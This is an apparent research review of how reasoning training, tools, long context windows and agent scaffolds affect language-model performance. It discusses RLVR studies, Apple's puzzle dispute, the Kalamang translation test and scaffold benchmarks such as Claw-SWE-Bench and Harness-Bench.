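| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

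Two of the models could carry out both operations almost perfectly but learned nothing about combining them, because they never produced a correct solution for the algorithm to reward. Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

Having every component was therefore not enough, which counts against the simplest form of the unhobbling argument. But a small amount of direct teaching often made reinforcement learning effective. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions, which supplied part of the missing skill, and then applied reinforcement learning, which made that skill reliable. This increased the share of problems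 solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR reduced it by 0.5.

Qu also found that testing skills separately can miss a skill that a model has. Models that had seen G only inside combined examples failed almost every question about G alone after 300 such examples, yet they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution.

An average can also stay the same while a model becomes able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems most at risk of being lost were those the starting model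 rarely solved.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced this trade-off in a simple image classifier that had seen some categories much more often than others. Reinforcement learning on the rare categories at first increased the number of images the classifier could label correctly within several attempts. With longer training, it forgot the common categories and that number fell. They suggest that prolonged training helps most where the base model is weak, because it has less skill to lose. In mathematics, where models are already strong, forgetting can hide progress on hard problems.

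The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing behaviour. Training order cannot fully explain the dispute, since Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to base models in mathematics.

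These experiments support a modest version of Aschenbrenner's claim. Pretraining supplies much of what reasoning training uses, and small interventions can have large effects. But some of those interventions teach the model how to choose and combine its skills, and the skills may be useless for the task without that training.

### How far the gains spread

Reinforcement learning needs a training environment, which consists of tasks, a place for the model to act and a way to score the result. Developers can build one fairly easily for writing programs, which can be scored with tests, but it is much harder to build one for giving advice whose value becomes clear a year later. We should therefore expect abilities to improve unevenly unless skills learned in one environment carry over widely.

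The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and require few new ideas. Similarly, METR has suggested that agents did better on its MirrorCode tasks than on an older set because the MirrorCode tasks come with precise specifications that agents can check, and because AI companies may already train on similar tasks.

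This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. One analyst looked for evidence of it in the tasks that METR uses to estimate the length of tasks that models can complete. The analyst had GPT-5.4 grade each task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task needed new ideas and whether it resembled likely training tasks. The analyst then tested whether these properties predicted where four recent models did better or worse than expected for a task's length.

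Almost none did. The three properties that had seemed most promising had small effects, and one of those effects was the opposite of what was expected. Whether known methods were enough to solve the task had a barely statistically significant effect on one of three measures.

However, these tasks were poorly suited to finding the pattern. A program can grade all of them, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the study compared checkable technical tasks only with each other and left out most office work. GPT-5.4's grades may also have been wrong. The analyst still thought the uneven profile was real, and suspected that two factors mattered: how similar a task was to training tasks, and whether a solution could be improved in small steps.

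Even a clear correlation would have two possible explanations. Tasks with quick feedback may be easier for any agent because it can find and fix its errors. Developers can also train models most easily on these tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare performance on tasks that are equally easy to check, some similar to the training environments and some not.

Some training transfers to other subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a single carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One problem cannot have taught much about those sciences, so the knowledge probably came from pretraining. The training may have released a general way of working through problems.

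The training may also have taught the model how to present an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's apparent transfer comes from answer format. A correct solution can receive no credit if the model doesn't put the answer where the grading program looks for it. Training in mathematics could fix that habit and raise scores in every subject without improving the model's reasoning.

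Like mathematics tests, physics and chemistry tests have definite answers, so good results on them do not rebut Kannegieter's objection that most work has no clear criterion of success.

Developers could try to solve this by building environments for many more kinds of work. If that succeeded, it might produce the general worker that Aschenbrenner predicted. But the worker's range would then depend partly on how many kinds of work developers had trained it to do, and less on general ability already in the base model.

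## What do tools and longer context contribute?

A developer who cannot train a language model for every kind of work can still give it a calculator, a search engine or the relevant documents. The model receives the documents and the tools' results as text in its context window. Because this text comes from outside the model, it is harder to tell how much of the resulting ability the model already had.

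### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks how warm it was in Beijing on a particular day, and the model can use a weather service.

1. The scaffold adds a description of each tool to the context, including its name and the details it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format. It names the weather tool and fills in the city and the date.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the program.
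4. The scaffold adds the program's output to the context as text.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It may make another request or answer the user.

The temperature comes entirely from the tool. Similarly, a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, can carry out a million steps without error. As in the earlier calculator example, the model still has to identify when it needs a tool, request the right thing and check whether the result makes sense. If it enters the wrong year, the result will be correct for that year but won't answer the original question.

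Models usually need training to use tools reliably. Toolformer learned when to call its tools through a small amount of extra training. A more recent recipe first trains the model to imitate solutions that show when and how to run code, then uses reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, which lets the model discover when code helps. The tool still does the calculations, so part of the gain comes from the tool and part from this training. Pretraining provides much of the understanding of the problem that the model needs to make a sensible request.

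A model can also know how to use a tool on a problem and still not do it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* gives the example of a puzzle that asks for the shortest series of moves. The author first asked Claude what kind of algorithm suited such problems, and Claude named one. When the author gave it the puzzle in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. In the author's experience, models often fail to apply what they know without such a question. The question contained no part of the solution, so it seems to have released knowledge Claude already had, although the program did the searching.

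To judge when a tool is useful, a model must be able to recognise when none is. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models with either no tool or only an irrelevant one, and linked stronger reasoning to more "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool or uses one that doesn't fit.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about tools began with an experiment that barred them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how well models could reason as puzzles became longer while the rules stayed the same. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles, each with an adjustable size N:

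- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a line have to swap sides. This takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
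- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with close counterparts that answered without long reasoning, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and used a simulator to check every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around this point they started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. In failed attempts, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and wasted its remaining tokens.

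Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had measured the ability to write out long answers more than reasoning. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not for 13. One model that stopped early wrote that it did so to keep its answer from getting too long. Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple team had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

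The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called his reply a joke full of errors. Claude Opus had written most of it. But each of its objections can be checked separately, and the one about River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues responded by leaving out the cases it concerned. However, the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair version can be solved in 11 moves.

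The output limit explains much less. At Lawsen's rate, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the start.

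*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a move. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle, then put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. Its output listed 40 more moves and stated after move 63 that the puzzle was finished, although a solution needs at least 127 moves. The model was evidently no longer tracking the disks' positions correctly.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggested that small errors might add up. With 13 disks, a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete all 8,191 moves only 44% of the time. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate there was 95%, it got about one move in 600 wrong, and at that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 65% of the time.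 Its success rate was close to zero, so its error rate per move must have been higher on larger puzzles.

Randomness in token choice does not explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it still solved 18.2% of puzzles of that size.

### What changed when models could write code

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They usually produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The puzzle is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program from their training data.

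The River Crossing tests by Khan and colleagues show more clearly what the tool and the model each contribute. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial case and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the versions with two to five pairs. They usually chose to write a program that tried every possible sequence of crossings, starting with the shortest, and left the search to the computer.

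The puzzle, with 20 pairs and a boat for four, had too many possibilities to try them all, so each model had to find a strategy. GPT-4o chose a plausible but faulty one and used Python to generate a complete but invalid solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but found the failure by simulating the plan in Python, then chose another method, tested it and solved the puzzle. Both models had the same kind of tool, so the different results came from how they used it. This is one case and does not show how often either model would succeed.

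Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. They also doubted that a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. The o4-mini result counts against the second argument, since the model failed by hand but could write a program, detect that its plan was wrong and change it.

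Lawrence Chan, another critic quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ChatGPT comes with a code interpreter. Whether to include such tools depends on whether we want to know what a company can do with the product or what ability is already in the weights.

The two sides' results on Tower of Hanoi are consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the algorithm as a program, which may be why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. The model couldn't apply it hundreds of times in text without an error, but a computer could do that for it. The critics can fairly conclude that requiring a full list of moves hid knowledge the model already had, but not that the model could carry out the whole procedure itself.

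The Apple team can conclude that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures in text, which matters wherever a program can't do the work instead. Four puzzles are not enough to support their broader suggestion that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also describes later research in which models solved visual puzzles using superficial shortcuts, so high scores have not settled whether the models can reason generally.

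For Aschenbrenner's forecast, it may not matter whether the model or a tool carries out the steps, because a remote worker would have a computer anyway. But a code interpreter only helps with the parts of a job that someone can express as a program, such as totaling a client's invoices, and not with judging whether the client will accept a compromise.

### Scores with and without tools

A model may score higher with a tool without using the tool well. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without tools such as a code interpreter. Tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent as models called tools more often. The models tended to narrow a problem to the part the tool could compute. For instance, a model might check a mathematical claim on many numbers but never prove it. Its answer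 could be right even though it had not done the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found a similar problem with tools for examining images. It tested six models on five benchmarks and intervened at several points to see whether the answers depended on what the tools returned. In many runs, the model called a tool but made no real use of the result. In others, it used the result but planned its calls badly. A minority of runs accounted for most of the rise in average accuracy, so the average overstated how often tool use helped.

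### Learning Kalamang from a book

A longer context window lets people give a model more knowledge without any tool, as text it reads before it starts work. A skill library, a set of prewritten instructions for particular kinds of task, works the same way. Aschenbrenner treated longer context as equivalent to a large increase in training computation. He argued that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His evidence was a chart of how well two Gemini models predicted text as their context grew. The chart shows that earlier text helps a model predict later text, but not that a model can learn a job from a company's documents, which is what the company needs.

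His Kalamang example is closer to that. Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang and asked them to translate, and Google later used the same test for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Aschenbrenner's account, the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang at "human-level", as well as a person could learn to from the same book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) questioned that comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction. The person compared with the model was not fluent in Kalamang and rated both their own translations and the model's.

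The 500-page book contains grammatical explanations and more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family, for a combined test of 100 sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its characters and words matched a reference translation.

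| Text added to the context | Approximate tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

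The example sentences alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the lead shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers laid out the example sentences clearly with word-by-word notes.

The explanations still produced much better scores than no added text, and doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this mainly to vocabulary. Across prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the added text, and the explanations brought no significant benefit beyond that.

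The model itself therefore contributed an ability to translate new sentences by comparing them with examples. That ability is general and useful, but it is less than Aschenbrenner suggested when he compared the model to a person learning from a textbook, because a person can also read a rule and apply it.

He also said that the model learned far more from reading the book in context than it would have from having it in its pretraining data. The evidence on this is mixed. Gemini did 6 to 12 points worse when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned it on the example sentences than when it read them in context. But a small translation model, fine-tuned on the same sentences for about an hour on one graphics processor, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost equal to Gemini with the whole book. It did worse into English, at 28.6.

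Gemini could use some grammatical information when it suited the task. The researchers wrote a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order, and added it to the examples. This prompt gave the best results of any when Gemini had to tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It also slightly improved Gemini's accuracy at labeling the parts of each word, to 46.1%, compared with 45.4% for the examples alone and 40.1% for the whole book.

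These results come from 2024 models, and Aycock and colleagues stress that the results do not show that language models cannot understand books. Newer reasoning models may make better use of the rules. But the result makes the example weaker support for onboarding, since much of what a new employee reads is explanations and policies, often without a worked example for each case.

### Advertised and usable context

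The advertised length of a context window is the most text a model will accept. The usable length is the most text it can receive while still finding and applying the parts that matter. Usable length depends on the task, because finding one name in a long report is easier than combining facts from 50 pages.

In the Kalamang test, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted up to a million tokens, so the whole book fitted easily. Yet 800 tokens of well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the book's 99,600 tokens did, and translations into English that were almost as good.

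Extra text can also lower a model's score. Aycock and colleagues repeated the test with Guarani, a language Gemini already knew a little. Translating into English, Gemini scored 41.3 with no added text, 41.8 with a grammar book's examples, 38.7 with the whole book, and 34.5 with only the book's explanations. Length may not be the only cause, since the explanations may have distracted the model from the translation. In Nepali, which Gemini knew better, the whole book lowered the score by less than a point.

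More recently, *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on a deduction game in which they had to keep track of what they had learned over many turns. Each model was tested with and without a table of the remaining possibilities. According to the paper's summary of results, the table reduced incorrect deductions for both models, but the detailed discussion describes the rate for the older model, GPT-4o-mini, as similar with and without it. Giving the table to only a minority of players made the whole group's accusations almost as accurate as when every player had it.

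Such a table mainly organises information that players gain during the game. If it helps, the model was not making full use of the record it had already read. Better organisation can therefore release some ability without adding facts. But a program has to build the table, or search the book for the 800 tokens that matter, and the model also benefits from that work.

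## How can a scaffold make an unchanged model solve more?

A scaffold can include a program that tabulates clues or searches a book for useful sentences. Aschenbrenner's main examples of what scaffolds can do, however, came from programming. GPT-3.5 with a scaffold outscored plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. By his account, GPT-4 could fix about 2% of them on its own and 14% to 23% inside Devin, an agent built by the company Cognition.

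Researchers have since largely moved to revised versions of both benchmarks. HumanEval+ has many more tests per problem, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of tasks that people screened. Agents with web search could still find the official fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the tasks come from public discussions on GitHub. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave its agents no web search. In *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 started with only a command line and a short prompt, and it solved 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the test. That is far above Devin's score, with much less scaffold, although the two sets of tasks differ.

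### The basic loop

The simplest agent acts, observes the result and repeats. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes such a scaffold, in which the model issues one command at a time:

```
history = task
repeat:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "submit": stop
    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

To fix a faulty program, the model might list the files, open one, change a line and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message is added to the history and the model can try something else. Without the loop, it would have to guess what the files contain and get the fix right the first time. The loop supplies facts about the environment and lets the model use any ability it has to correct its mistakes.

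A scaffold can add a plan, a list of subtasks that the model sees at every turn and updates as it works. Fan and colleagues tested four models with and without a plan, keeping the loop the same. With a plan, weaker models kept going long enough to attempt a fix and solved more tasks. Stronger models solved about as many either way, but the plan cut costs by reducing repeated checks after a fix.

Other results on planning conflict. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Tools produced most of the gain, while an instruction to plan lowered the average score both on questions that need several lookups and on school mathematics. On the lookup questions, the model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. But in *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an agent for testing cell-biology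 software, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4% when one agent both planned and carried out the work. The two papers tested rather different kinds of planning, since Liu only added an instruction to the prompt, whereas AblateCell divided the work between two roles.

Long tasks also need context management, because the history eventually fills the context window. The most complete method that Fan and colleagues tested always keeps the original task and the latest turns. When the history passes a first limit, the scaffold replaces long, old tool outputs with short notes and saves the originals elsewhere. If the history is still too long, the model summarises the oldest part.

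This helped most with small context windows, mainly by preventing runs from ending early when the window filled up. The agents behaved much as before but could work for longer. They rarely retrieved the saved originals, and having that option didn't improve accuracy.

### Choosing among several attempts

A scaffold can also ask for several solutions and submit one that passes a check, such as a set of tests or the judgement of a second model. A high pass@k shows that there is often a correct solution to find, but the scaffold still has to find it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of success when the scaffold picks at random among the accepted attempts:

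S = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))ᴺ]

Here p is the chance that an attempt is correct, and N is the number of attempts. The checker accepts a share t of correct attempts and a share f of incorrect ones. The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N attempts.

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and makes ten attempts. The checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones. Each attempt then has a 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 chance of being correct and accepted, and a 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 chance of being incorrect and accepted. So 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of accepted attempts are correct. The checker accepts at least one attempt 98% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of 78%.

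The table repeats the calculation for other checkers and numbers of attempts.

| Checker accepts | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers, no incorrect ones | 30% | 66% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% of correct, 10% of incorrect | 27% | 57% | 78% | 79% |
| 90% of correct, 30% of incorrect | 27% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| 90% of correct, 60% of incorrect | 27% | 38% | 39% | 39% |

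With ten attempts, a perfect checker raises the model's success rate by 67 percentage points, from 30% unaided to 97%. The three imperfect checkers raise it by 48, 26 and 9 points. Going from ten to 100 attempts then adds almost nothing, because the success rate cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Repeated attempts help less on real problems, because some are much harder than others. Llama 3 8B solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra judges may not help, since on a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of eight models.

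More attempts can even do harm. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains, a model solves the easy problems within a few attempts. Later attempts go to the hard ones, where a wrong program that passes the tests is more likely than a right one. If wrong answers are harmful enough, it is better not to attempt the problem at all.

When a scaffold successfully selects a solution from several attempts, the model has written that solution, but the ability to recognise it may have come from elsewhere. If the selection relies on tests written by a person, that person has supplied part of the judgement. A model that reliably picks out its own best attempt is using an ability it already had.

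### Can training replace the scaffold?

If a scaffold only gave a model good working habits, the model should be able to learn them through training. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They ran a small model in a scaffold, recorded every step, trained a model of the same size on the records, and then tested the trained model without the scaffold.

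One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The original model succeeded 94.7% of the time with the mix of bracket types it had trained on, but 65.0% with a different mix. A simple scaffold used a checker that was always right. Whenever the checker found a mistake, the scaffold deleted the last four brackets and had the model write them again, which raised the scores to 99.6% and 87.3%.

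The trained models learned to signal their own mistakes and rewrite the last four brackets. They reached at most 97.0% on the familiar mix and 68.0% on the other. They had learned to go back, but they no longer had a perfect checker to signal when they should.

The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle where a player pushes a box through a small grid onto a target. The scaffold used A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of possible positions and explores the most promising first. At each position, the model chose two moves for the search to consider. Together, the model and the search solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set weighted towards longer solutions. Trained models of the same size stayed close to the original model's much lower score, and more training examples didn't close the gap. Larger models narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13.

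However, A* can solve these puzzles without a language model, although the model's suggestions shortened the record of the search by about 36%. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability in the model.

Gai and colleagues also proved that a scaffold can add computation that the model cannot do directly. For example, a model might only be able to determine whether a one-way street leads directly from one junction to another. To find out whether any route connects two junctions, the scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached from the first and queries the model for streets from those to others. For a map of 100 junctions, it needs at most 10,000 queries.

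The limits described earlier apply to a transformer that has to answer from the whole map by itself. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such model of practical size can answer correctly for every map, however large, whether it answers immediately or after a chain of thought whose length grows only logarithmically with the map's size.

The proof supports the view that scaffolds contribute something of their own, since the scaffold does all the searching and a lookup table could replace the model. The proof doesn't cover long chains of thought, in which a model could in principle do the search itself. In a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, a model trained to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well without a scaffold as with one. Some scaffolds may therefore stop being useful as models learn to reason at length.

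Scaffolds can also help without a search program or a perfect checker. For competition mathematics, Gai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B write many independent solutions, then read them in groups and write a new solution from each group. This raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%, but took 85 calls to the model and therefore much more computation. The scaffold contained no mathematics, so the model must have done all the mathematical work. Training the same model on records of this process brought it to only about 36%, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way did better than the scaffolded 1.7B model.

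### Strong models writing scaffolds for weak ones

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models answered 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what characters believe or want. A typical question is where a character will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each strong model received a sample of 195 questions with answers, wrote a scaffold and improved it over several rounds.

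GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to an average of 76.3%, and the best one, written by GPT-5.5, raised it to 91.2%. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a scaffold, so a scaffold again lifted a weaker model above a stronger one, as when GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4.

The gains were smaller for a stronger model. Five of the scaffold-writing models also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score rose from 76.1% to an average of 87.1%. With scaffolds from the same five models, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose to 75.0%. Nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from one benchmark, and in 9 of 20 comparisons the scaffolds lowered its score, mostly on tests where it was already doing well.

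Every scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini made sure answers came in the right format, and nearly all used different procedures for different benchmarks. More than half contained programs that worked out some answers without the model. Few scaffolds took a vote among several attempts or called the model a second time to check an answer.

Those programs answered many of the questions themselves. In one benchmark, most answers depended on whether a character had seen a change, and scaffolds that recorded how they produced their answers used code or fixed rules for about 94% of the questions. Across all four benchmarks, scaffolds that relied more on code tended to score higher. Three of the strongest, which scored 88% to 91%, used code or fixed rules for 98% to 100% of all questions. They hardly used GPT-5.4-mini, so their scores show very little about what it can do.

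Qian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that scaffolds mainly recover "latent competence", because the gains were largest where the weaker model had the most room to improve. This is weak evidence, because a model that already scores 98% can gain at most two points whatever the cause. The knowledge seems to have come largely from the model that wrote the scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 71.1% to 85.6% as Claude Opus 4.7 put more reasoning effort into writing them.

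The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are better evidence of hidden ability. They raised its score by 17 to 22 points. The model could apparently work out rules for these questions that it failed to apply when answering them one at a time. But it also had 195 correct answers to learn from.

### Generic procedure and task knowledge

These gains come from generic procedure and task knowledge. Generic procedure, such as combining several solutions or trying again after a failed test, helps a model apply what it can do. Task knowledge is what the designer has worked out about a particular kind of problem, such as a rule for predicting where a character will look. *Mingbird* (2026) compares a scaffolded model to an expert system in which the model provides most of the subject knowledge and the scaffold provides the procedure. The strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini provided subject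 knowledge as well as procedure.

You can often tell which source is at work by reading a scaffold's code and prompts. HarnessCompass, a system that automatically improves scaffolds, rejects any change that names a particular task or test, and any code that runs only when words specific to certain tasks appear. It accepts a general rule with a condition for when to use it. For example, it would accept "Run the tests before submitting" but reject "if the task mentions the payment page, edit this file." GPT-5.4's success rate still rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds under this restriction, so generic procedures can bring a sizeable gain in programming.

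An evaluator should also count how many answers the scaffold produces without calling the model, and then rerun the test with random guesses in place of the model's outputs. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold was solving the problems with little help from the model.

Even a generic procedure, such as searching for a route, may supply memory and computation. A procedure can also be worded generally but be useful only for a narrow set of tasks. For example, an instruction to install missing packages before running a program suits thousands of software projects but is useless for drafting a contract. Testing how general a procedure is requires running it on other kinds of task.

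## Do scaffold gains carry over to other tasks and other models?

If language models have a lot of latent general ability, as Aschenbrenner argued, a scaffold that releases it should help with tasks its designers didn't consider. It should also help any model that faces the same obstacle.

The rival explanations predict narrower gains. A scaffold may supply knowledge. Strong models wrote scaffolds of this kind to help GPT-5.4-mini predict what characters believe. Such a scaffold should help almost any weak model answer those questions, but it should not help a model fix faulty software. If a developer has trained a model inside a particular scaffold, the gain may depend on that pairing, and other models may do no better in that scaffold than in others.

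A scaffold that helps only with the tasks its designers had in mind has not released a general ability. Gains on many other tasks would not prove that it had, because a scaffold can also help by supplying something the model lacks. Web search, for example, helps with many kinds of work by supplying outside information.

### Studies that find large differences

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. HAL usually runs each model both in a scaffold made for that test and in one generalist scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

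In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving that large would otherwise take roughly two years.

They also compared how well models and scaffolds explain differences in score. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of a run, then added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. But this comparison may understate the importance of models, because stronger models usually cost more, and so cost had probably already accounted for part of their advantage.

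The gains carried over unevenly. On a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that had models debug their own code made them more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing the web and reading files, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of their results depend on a single baseline, a generalist scaffold. If that baseline had offered no tools, many of the other scaffolds would have appeared to give very large gains. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere.

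In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose scaffolds with three models on 350 real software faults in eight groups of programming languages. They ran every combination three times. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the success rate ranged from 38.5% to 62.8% depending on the scaffold. With each of the other two models, the best and worst scaffolds were about 10 percentage points apart.

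Here the ranking of scaffolds partly carried over between models. Hermes Agent did best and GenericAgent did worst with all three models. The gaps between scaffolds were less stable. Nanobot trailed Hermes Agent by 10.3 points with Qwen but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work, including business operations. Ten models each worked in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks without images or other media. A program graded the files each agent left behind and gave partial credit. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between scaffolds.

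The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose. But Goose gave the best result of all seven scaffolds with GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash. Six of the seven scaffolds came first with at least one model, though some led by only a fraction of a point, and Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

*EverydayBench* (2026) covers 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking things up, comparing options and preparing documents. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of them in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and 10 in Qwen Code. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a single model, which OpenAI also makes.

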